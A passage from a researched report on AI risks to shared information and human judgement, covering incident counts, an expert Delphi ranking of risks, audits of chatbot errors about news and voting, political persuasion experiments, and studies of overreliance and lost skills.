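Overreliance and loss of agency make up all of domain 5, so together they account for at most 4% of incidents, although each appears in about a third of risk taxonomies. In the misinformation domain, 105 of the 109 incidents concern false or misleading information, so at most four concern loss of consensus reality. Deliberate harms are much more common, with 193 incidents of fraud and targeted manipulation and 84 of disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale.

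Lack of capability or robustness accounts for 253 of the 261 safety incidents, so misalignment and dangerous capabilities together account for at most eight. This low count does not show that misalignment is unimportant, since much of the concern about it is about future systems. Nor would a low count show that harms that build up slowly are unimportant.

Incident records are more likely to include events that someone can report. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers often learn of a problem only after it reaches the press, while companies keep detailed records of how people use their products. Someone who is tricked out of their savings by a faked voice can report when it happened and how much they lost. If a million people gradually become less willing to check facts, there is no specific date, victim or sum of money to report, and the people affected may not know that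 anything has happened.

Dependence can therefore go unnoticed until it ends in a crisis. Nguyen and colleagues cite a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a chatbot character and withdrew from other activities before he died by suicide. An incident record can include a death and a lawsuit, but it probably would not have included the months of growing attachment alone.

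Counting incidents also hides how many people each one affects. OpenAI estimated that more than a million people may be emotionally attached to ChatGPT. An incident database might record this as a single entry, if it included it at all, and it would count the same as one biased hiring decision.

The database may also undercount overreliance because, judging by its totals, each incident seems to have only one main category. If a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot invented, the incident involves both false information and overreliance, but it would be counted under only one of them. Whoever classifies it may choose false information, since the invented cases are easier to see than the lawyer's habits.

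The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news reports, so the monitor probably has much the same bias as the first database. It can add incidents that the first database missed, but not harms that no journalist has noticed.

A record can include harms that are hard for victims to see, such as discrimination. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether a hiring program is biased, because that requires comparing many applicants. Such cases become public when someone makes the comparison. The count for discrimination may therefore be higher partly because people have looked harder for it. The count for overreliance could rise if researchers looked for it in a similar way, even if the harm itself stayed the same.

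Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access to companies' records. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Researchers could then check whether chatbots designed to hold people's attention lead to addictive use. They would also have to test and interview people to find out whether someone could do the same work without AI, or whether two neighbours still agree on basic facts, because they couldn't learn this from usage records alone.

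## How do experts and the public rank them against other AI risks?

Specialists in AI risk worry about loss of consensus reality far more than its place in risk frameworks suggests. In a survey of 272 specialists, 21.6% put it among their three greatest concerns, the same share that chose dangerous AI capabilities. Overreliance ranked eighth of 24 risks. But when the specialists estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030, overreliance fell to 20th, and loss of consensus reality was outside the top five.

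Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) published both rankings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The rankings differ partly because of how the team asked about severity, so neither settles how much these harms matter.

### How the experts rated the risks

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. To qualify, people needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

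Every expert saw all 24 of the Repository's risks and could choose up to three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. They estimated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

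The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm. The table condenses four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive content at most | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Election interference |
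| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalisation, nationwide disinformation | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global breakdown of truth and trust | Global democratic collapse |

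The other six are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, unequal treatment, human rights violations, and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. A risk that did substantial harm in all ten columns would therefore score no higher than one that did substantial harm in only one.

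MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* converts these answers into a score from 1 to 5 by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. Suppose an expert is certain that one risk will do substantial harm, and gives another risk a 20% chance of each level. Both score 3, but only the second has any chance of catastrophe. Ranking risks by score can therefore give a different order from ranking them by their chance of catastrophe.

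### What concerned them most

The next table compares the two rankings and shows the chance of catastrophe that would remain if governments and organisations took pragmatic measures. The ranges in the last column are based on Saeri and colleagues' report that all 24 risks would still carry at least a 5% chance and only five would stay above 10%.

| Risk | Among experts' top three concerns | Severity without new measures | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures |
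|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2) | 26.8% | 3.49 | 12% |
| Concentration of power (6.1) | 23.5% | 3.47 | 11% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (4.1) | 22.1% | Outside top five | 5–10% |
| **Loss of consensus reality (3.2)** | 21.6% | Outside top five | 5–10% |
| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 21.6% | 3.49 | 12% |
| **Overreliance (5.1)** | 8th | 20th | 5–10% |
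| **Loss of human agency (5.2)** | Outside top five | Outside top five | 5–10% |
| False information (3.1) | Outside top five | 3.44 | 5–10% |
| Competition among developers or states (6.4) | Outside top five | 3.49 | 7% |
| Misalignment (7.1) | Outside top five | Outside top five | 9% |
| Unfair discrimination (1.1) | Outside top five | Outside top five | 5–10% |

Discrimination and misalignment are not among the five most common concerns, although risk taxonomies include both far more often than loss of consensus reality. The experts' priorities differ even more from those of large companies. Saeri and colleagues studied company documents and found no correlation between how severe experts judged a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it.

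The 21.6% share for loss of consensus reality is well above average, since people could choose only three of 24 risks and the average share can't exceed 12.5%. The differences near the top are small. The published percentages fit a total of about 213 respondents. If that total is right, 46 people chose loss of consensus reality, 47 chose disinformation and 57 chose weapons and cyberattacks, so one changed answer could have tied the first two.

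The count also depends on how the list divides its subjects. Respondents worried about public knowledge could choose loss of consensus reality, disinformation or both. The share who chose at least one must be between 22.1% and 43.7%, so harm to shared information may have been a more common concern than weapons alone. Weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap, and the share who chose at least one of those must be between 26.8% and 48.4%.

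The severity scores are close together too. Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, and Saeri and colleagues say typical scores cluster around the middle level, "substantial". So overreliance could rank 20th and still score within about half a point of the top risk.

Experts disagreed more about the chance of catastrophe. Without new measures, they put it at an average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. The figure for misalignment works out to about 17%, because they thought pragmatic measures would lower it by 8 points to 9%. False information still has a higher severity score than misalignment, presumably because experts thought it was more likely to cause serious harm short of catastrophe.

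The gap is much smaller when the experts assume pragmatic measures are taken. They then put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at most 4 percentage points above the chance from overreliance, loss of agency or loss of consensus reality. However, they may not have analysed each risk separately, since their severity scores fell by similar amounts for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. One expert, writing about overreliance, wondered whether people were simply subtracting a round number, such as 5 or 10 percentage points, from their estimates.

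### Why overreliance ranks eighth as a concern but 20th by severity

The two rankings may differ because different people produced them. All the experts could choose overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it were eligible to rate its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own fields more alarming, but also that specialists may be especially worried about the risks they study.

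Either effect would matter much for the order only if it were stronger in some fields than in others, which it may be. If people who study weapons expect disaster more readily than people who study how users behave, weapons will rank higher even when both groups have the same evidence. A fairer comparison would use only the people who rated both risks, and the team has published the data needed for this.

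The severity scale is a better explanation. It has separate columns for discrimination and privacy, but none for weakened judgement, lost skills or dependence. If half the adults in a country could no longer weigh up a medical decision without asking a chatbot, that would count on this scale only through its consequences, such as deaths or lost money.

Some experts did reason this way. One who rated loss of agency gave severe harm a 10% chance, partly because more people might die by suicide after relying on AI for emotional support. Another argued that overreliance was already causing more than negligible harm, because a lawyer who files a brief containing invented cases could easily cost someone $10,000.

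The missing columns can't be the whole explanation, because discrimination has its own column and still falls outside the top five. The financial column can also capture overreliance if experts add up small losses. If 200 million people each lost $5 by following bad chatbot advice, the total would be $1 billion, which counts as severe. Experts who think about one user at a time may not add up these losses.

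Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find the thresholds easier to picture for security problems than for gradual changes in society. Their results only partly support this. Inequality and unemployment would also develop gradually, yet experts gave them an 11% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures. Lost wages are easy to express in dollars, so the experts may have had more trouble with harms that have no obvious unit of measurement than with gradual ones.

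The scale is less restrictive for loss of consensus reality. Its highest level for toxic content includes a global breakdown of truth and trust in which people cannot tell what is true. But the lower levels in that column describe offensive material, harassment and disinformation campaigns. An expert who expected neighbours to agree on somewhat fewer facts in 2030 than in 2025 would find no matching description there. They could use the column on democratic norms only if they thought the disagreement would damage elections or institutions.

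People may also have considered different things when answering the two questions. Both questions covered the same five years, but "concern" can include how hard a harm would be to undo. One expert who chose overreliance described it as silent, self-reinforcing and extremely difficult to reverse once institutions depend on AI. Another chose loss of agency because people might neglect it until 2030, and by then the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes could have passed. Someone with this view could give a risk a low severity score for the next five years and still put it among their top three concerns without contradicting themselves.

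The researchers published only a small selection of comments, so the comments here don't show how common each argument was. But they suggest that the severity ranking is a poor guide to harms that people expect to emerge slowly and persist.

### What the experts counted as false information

False information ranked fifth in severity, the highest of any information or autonomy harm. The category covers only unintended errors, but some experts seem to have included deliberate deception. One justified a high rating by citing the money people lose to scams, which belong to a separate category. Another wrote that false information keeps fascist governments in power. The ranking may therefore partly reflect worry about propaganda and fraud.

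The comment on scams also gives the threshold for catastrophe as $20 billion, although it is $100 billion in the published scale. A lower threshold would make catastrophe seem more likely. The $20 billion figure also appears in comments on discrimination and cyberattacks, so if the mistake affected the results, the effect wasn't limited to false information.

More basically, it is unclear how much of a harm AI has to cause for the harm to count. An expert who rated loss of consensus reality listed the cost of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths linked to disputes during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI can be responsible for only part of these losses. One panel member asked whether the team wanted the total harm or the difference from a world without AI.

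In a comment on Slattery's forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo raised a related objection. He wondered how much the probabilities would change if the experts had estimated the same harms from all sources, not just AI. If they barely changed, people might be linking AI to existing dangers simply because it is becoming part of everything. The objection is strongest for old problems such as fraud, propaganda and political division, and weaker for emotional dependence on chatbots, which is almost entirely new.

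Not everyone on the panel thought AI would make much difference to what people believe. One expert pointed out that many people already know little about public affairs and pick up false claims from sources such as television news. On this view, that limits how much worse AI can make things.

### Whose views the rankings represent

The panel included people from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 20% of them completed the survey. Other panel members put themselves forward. People who volunteer for a long survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

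The experts are also not trained forecasters. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions do. The totals are another reason for caution. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new measures are taken. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion, because they didn't ask about the combined chance and a single disaster could count under several risks.

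If the experts overestimated every risk by a similar amount, their probabilities would be wrong but the ranking would stay much the same. Differences between fields are a bigger problem for the ranking, because the group eligible to rate each risk varied. It ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and 112 claimed expertise in loss of consensus reality.

The panel didn't represent the public, but the experts thought ordinary people were the most vulnerable. They rated AI users and others affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers usually one level lower. Overreliance ranked low for severity overall, but in health care the experts considered it as serious a source of vulnerability as discrimination and loss of privacy.

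Opinion polls can show whether the public shares the experts' concerns only if the questions are similar. If a poll asks about each risk separately, most people could say they are very worried about all of them. If 60% said this about misinformation, it wouldn't show that the public is more worried than the experts, who could choose only three risks. A poll that asks only about "misinformation" also can't show which of the Repository's categories people have in mind.

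Some surveys ask business and political leaders to rank dangers of every kind, from war to extreme weather. Leaders who put misinformation near the top may be thinking of misinformation from politicians, newspapers or social media, so their answers don't show how they would rank it among AI risks.

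## Is AI degrading the information people share?

Chatbots often give wrong answers about news and voting, and in experiments they can change people's political opinions. Researchers have not shown that these effects have left any society with fewer shared facts. Most of the evidence comes from audits of chatbots' answers and from experiments that measure individuals' beliefs. There is much less evidence about whole societies, and it gives some support to those who doubt that AI is degrading shared information.

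### Errors in answers about news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest tests of AI news answers. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the figure was 81% when minor faults were included.

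The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems as well as those with false statements. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and include attributing a wrong claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Gemini raised the sourcing average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. If all four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

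The assistants seem to be improving. In a BBC test published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant problems, compared with 37% in the later test when measured in a similar way.

The EBU didn't compare the assistants with other ways of getting news, so we can't tell from its error rate whether people who switch to chatbots end up worse informed. In a study published in 2005, Scott Maier asked the sources for American newspaper stories to check them, and they reported errors in 61% of the stories. Maier used a different standard, so the figures don't show that chatbots are more accurate than newspapers. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with AI assistants for an audience.

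In 2025, still only 7% of people who follow news online used AI assistants for it, though the share was 15% among those under 25. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. This suggests that many users notice errors, which makes them less likely to believe those errors, but a survey can't measure how many errors go unnoticed.

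### Errors in answers about voting

Several groups tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Fifteen were ordinary questions about topics such as registration, postal voting and identification. The other five invited the model to agree with a false or misleading claim, for example about non-citizens voting.

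| Model | Accurate and complete in English | In Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | Under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

About 6% of the English answers were outdated and another 6% were wrong in some other way. An outdated answer made the first-time voter in the earlier example miss her registration deadline. Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of the answers could have seriously misled a voter. The share could be higher by their own definitions, because they classed another 16% as incomplete, and that category includes answers that omit a step without which officials may reject a ballot. The Spanish results show that an information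 harm can also be a discrimination harm.

These figures probably don't represent the whole country. The researchers chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, where outdated answers are more likely. They asked each question once and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

The models handled false claims, such as well-known conspiracy theories, much better than ordinary questions about local procedure, perhaps because journalists and officials have published many rebuttals of the theories. All six models refuted most of the false claims in English, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time.

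In October, The Washington Post set six chatbots a harder task, asking them to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides and failed to name the congressional district in 48% of them. They named the wrong district in 22% of the rest, or about 11% of all the guides. ChatGPT also invented a Senate race in Missouri. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in May that Forum AI, in another test, found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

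It's harder to say how many voters saw such answers. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October were using chatbots for election information. But Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. That question was apparently broader, covering AI in general. Many people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. According to Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes.

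None of these tests tracked what voters did with the answers, and some errors matter more than others. Someone who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may not receive a ballot, while someone who gets the wrong district will still receive one with the right candidates.

### How well chatbots persuade

Two large sets of experiments, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, measured how far chatbots can shift political opinions. The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these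 participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

A typical conversation with an AI model moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In the one experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive.

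| Change | Extra persuasion, in points | Accuracy of the model's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Higher, among models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% accurate instead of 78% |
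| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 | 2.2 points lower |

Most changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would shift opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

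The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than truth. The number of claims mattered more, and a model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of accurate ones. This is still bad for the information ecosystem, because someone who only wants to win an argument could spread falsehoods without intending to.

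In the *Nature* paper *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds and changed candidate preferences more than political advertising usually does. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Wilkins reports in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds* that roughly one in 25 of the more than 2,000 participants in the American experiment changed their choice of candidate. Models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

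It is doubtful whether this would happen outside an experiment. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and they had also agreed to talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues describe people's attention as the critical bottleneck, because few may choose to have a long and demanding political discussion with a chatbot.

If all of the 8% of Americans who asked chatbots about the midterms had used one that argued for the same party, and one in 25 had changed their vote, roughly 0.3% of adults would have switched. Only about 0.1% would still have been affected a month later. A shift of this size could decide a very close race, but rival campaigns with similar tools would partly offset each other.

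### Synthetic content and the sceptics' case

Another fear is that cheap AI text, images and video will crowd out reliable material. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Russell and colleagues that AI had written all or part of about 9% of American news articles. This is a share of what outlets publish, not of what people read, and an article written with AI may be accurate.

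Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case against alarm over AI misinformation in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They considered whether generative AI might make misinformation worse by increasing its quantity, improving its quality or personalising it. On quantity, they argued that demand is the main limit. The internet already holds far more false material than anyone could read, most people see little of it, and a small minority who seek it out account for most of the exposure. On quality, they noted that propagandists could already make convincing fakes with ordinary editing tools, and that crude ones often worked as well. On personalisation, they argued that tailored messages still have to reach people, and that there was little evidence that tailoring makes messages much more persuasive.

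Audits of the 2024 elections broadly support them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), examined cases that the magazine *Wired* had collected worldwide. Half of them (39) involved no intent to deceive. Some politicians, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have produced the deceptive half cheaply without AI, for instance by hiring an impersonator or giving a real video a false caption. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election, and 11 across the European and French elections.

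Like incident databases, these audits miss fakes that never became public, so they can't show that fakes had no effect. Image and video generators have also improved since 2024, so a skilled forger now has less of an advantage over an amateur.

The argument about demand is weaker for chatbots, because it assumes that people choose what they read. When a chatbot searches the web, it chooses the sources for them. In one of the Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a voter-guide website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The owner, who has since corrected the error, told the reporters that it was a small trial site and that he was "just a guy with a laptop". Few voters would have found the site themselves, but ChatGPT could have repeated its error to anyone in the county who asked.

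People can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Earlier research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which published the test in ten states, found that propagandists can influence chatbots by targeting subjects on which little authoritative information exists. A flood of synthetic text may therefore have little effect on chatbots' answers about a famous subject, such as a presidential candidate's record, but much more on their answers about a county's polling arrangements.

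### Do personalised answers split audiences?

The two neighbours in the earlier example would lose their common picture of reality only if a chatbot gave them different accounts of the same events and those accounts changed what they believed. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) provides some evidence for the first condition. It compared people who used a conversational AI to research a controversial subject with people who used an ordinary search engine. The AI users asked more one-sided questions, and the bias grew when the researchers gave the AI opinions that matched the user's.

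Evidence from social media makes the second step doubtful. In a study with Meta, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed more than 23,000 Facebook users about a third less content from sources that shared their politics for three months around the 2020 US election. This had no measurable effect on users' hostility to the other side, the extremity of their views or their belief in false claims. Three months may be too short to undo opinions formed over many years, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations can adapt to a user more closely than a news feed can. Even so, researchers have looked hard for political effects of filter bubbles and found much less than the popular idea suggests.

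Personalisation also adds little to a chatbot's power to persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the participants' views and backgrounds, the persuasive effect grew by only 0.4 points. This supports the third argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier, but it isn't direct evidence about the neighbours' problem. The experiment measured whether tailored arguments move people towards one position, whereas the neighbours' views would diverge because each hears more of what they already think.

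The midterm tests are mildly reassuring because the models refuted false claims even when the question was plainly biased. But de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation with no user history, which removed most of what a chatbot could adapt to.

### Do uniform answers narrow what people read?

A contrary worry is that everyone will get the same answer from the same few systems. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed Americans' Google searches from March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when the page had an AI summary, compared with 15% when it didn't. The kind of search may explain part of the difference, because Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which a short text can answer. People who stop at an AI summary might also have read only the first result before summaries were introduced.

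The experimental evidence about writing is better. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. A study that looked only at individual writers would have found the gain in creativity but missed the loss of variety.

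How far this applies to news is uncertain, and for some questions uniformity is desirable. Everyone in a county should get the same registration deadline, for example. But a shared source also produces shared errors. If the same chatbot gave 1,000 people the same wrong date, their agreement would make them more confident, whereas people who each misremember a date in their own way can correct one another when they talk.

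Personalisation and uniformity can occur together. Two neighbours might get answers drawn from the same three websites but with different selections of facts. But the two fears call for opposite remedies, so developers given only the instruction to "protect the information ecosystem" in a framework would have to guess whether to make answers more alike or more varied.

### Distrust of true material

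Even fakes that nobody believes can do damage by making people doubt genuine evidence. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed versions of a fake video of Barack Obama to 2,005 British people. The deceptive versions were more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and viewers who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing true reports as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. It won politicians some support when people had read about a scandal, but it largely failed when they had seen a video of it. Video was therefore still fairly convincing evidence, but the experiments ended in 2022, and realistic fake videos have since become much easier to make.

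Distrust could do more harm than false belief because most of what people read is true. If 95 of every 100 news items are accurate, a reader who rejects one accurate item in ten will miss nine or ten true items, while a reader who believes every false item will be wrong about only five. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) made a similar argument with a simulation and concluded that helping people trust reliable news can achieve more than fighting misinformation. Warnings about AI fakes could therefore do harm if they make people suspicious of everything. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that several common measures against misinformation made people more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones.

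### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Chatbots' ability to produce facts quickly also makes them good at correcting mistaken beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims to be true. So a chatbot can be persuasive without being inaccurate, at least when it argues for something true.

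Ordinary use may also be less harmful than the audits suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* estimates that about 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots for political information before the 2024 election. In its experiments with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot about political issues improved knowledge as much as searching the internet did. The EBU's test lacked this comparison. However, the experiments covered national issues, which have plenty of reliable sources, and not local voting rules.

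Results also depend on the sources a chatbot uses. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* tested an AI voter guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a non-partisan reference site, with 2,474 voters in California and Texas in 2024. Those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility to the other party. They also rated it as accurate, although their ratings don't establish that it was. Macdonald (2026) reports that Semra Sevi and colleagues found large gains in knowledge in three other experiments, in which nearly 2,900 young voters with no party discussed their priorities with a chatbot designed to give voting advice.

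### From individuals to whole societies

Nearly all these experiments assign individuals at random and compare them with each other, so they can miss effects that spread between people. In the Facebook study, the participants' friends kept their usual feeds, so the study couldn't have detected any effect that changing everyone's feed at once would have had on what people said to one another. Adding up individual effects can also overstate the harm, because people talk to friends, see rival campaigns and forget.

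Marchal and colleagues at Google distinguish risks to individuals from risks to society, which they expect to arise as the effects of many interactions compound. They warn of "epistemic drift", in which AI systems gradually move away from human standards of knowledge and take public understanding with them. They present this as a risk to prepare for, and the evidence they cite that AI is already changing beliefs comes mainly from studies of individuals.

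General trends don't yet show a clear change. In the Reuters Institute's yearly survey of nearly 50 countries, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while chatbots were spreading quickly. If AI had sharply reduced trust, that figure should have fallen, unless something else raised trust at the same time. But trust in news is an imperfect measure of whether people agree on what is true, because two groups could come to believe different things while each trusted its own outlets as much as before.

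## Does relying on AI weaken people's judgement and control over their lives?

Relying on AI can weaken people's judgement about the task in front of them. In experiments, people often accept wrong answers from AI systems, and students who let a chatbot do their practice learn less. There is weaker evidence that experts lose skills they already have, or that people lose control over important decisions. Users can also become emotionally attached to chatbots, but studies disagree about whether this leaves them worse off.

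These effects are easier to test than the loss of shared facts, because researchers can give AI to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups.

### Accepting wrong answers

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these images the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

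Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Compared with participants who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

On these figures, access to the chatbot would raise people's average score as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. People can therefore trust AI too much and still do better with it than without it, so a high overreliance rate alone doesn't show that they should stop using it.

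Checking also takes time. If a chatbot gets one question in 100 wrong and each check takes five minutes, a user who checks everything will spend more than eight hours finding one mistake. It makes more sense to check only the answers that matter, such as the dose of a medicine, and not recipes or film recommendations. Reliance becomes a problem when people carry the habit of not checking from trivial questions to serious ones.

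### Learning less

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for letting a tool do some of one's mental work. Offloading saves effort, but a learner may need that effort to acquire a skill.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with a basic version of GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that their practice scores were 48% higher than those of students without AI, but their scores on a later exam without AI were 17% lower. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of simply giving answers. Their practice scores rose even more, but their exam scores were about the same as those of students who had practised without AI.

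A study of adult programmers found a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and they weren't clearly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than people who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have scored better because they were more curious. The quiz also came straight after a single session, and some of the gap between programmers with and without AI might close with practice.

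*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Again, the people who asked may have differed from the rest, so this is weaker evidence than the maths trial, which assigned the type of help at random.

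The best-known study of offloading, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is also one of the smallest. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also had weaker connections between brain regions while they wrote. This may only mean that they were working less hard, as people do when they use a calculator for arithmetic. The researchers later had ChatGPT users write without help to look for a lasting effect, but only nine took part.

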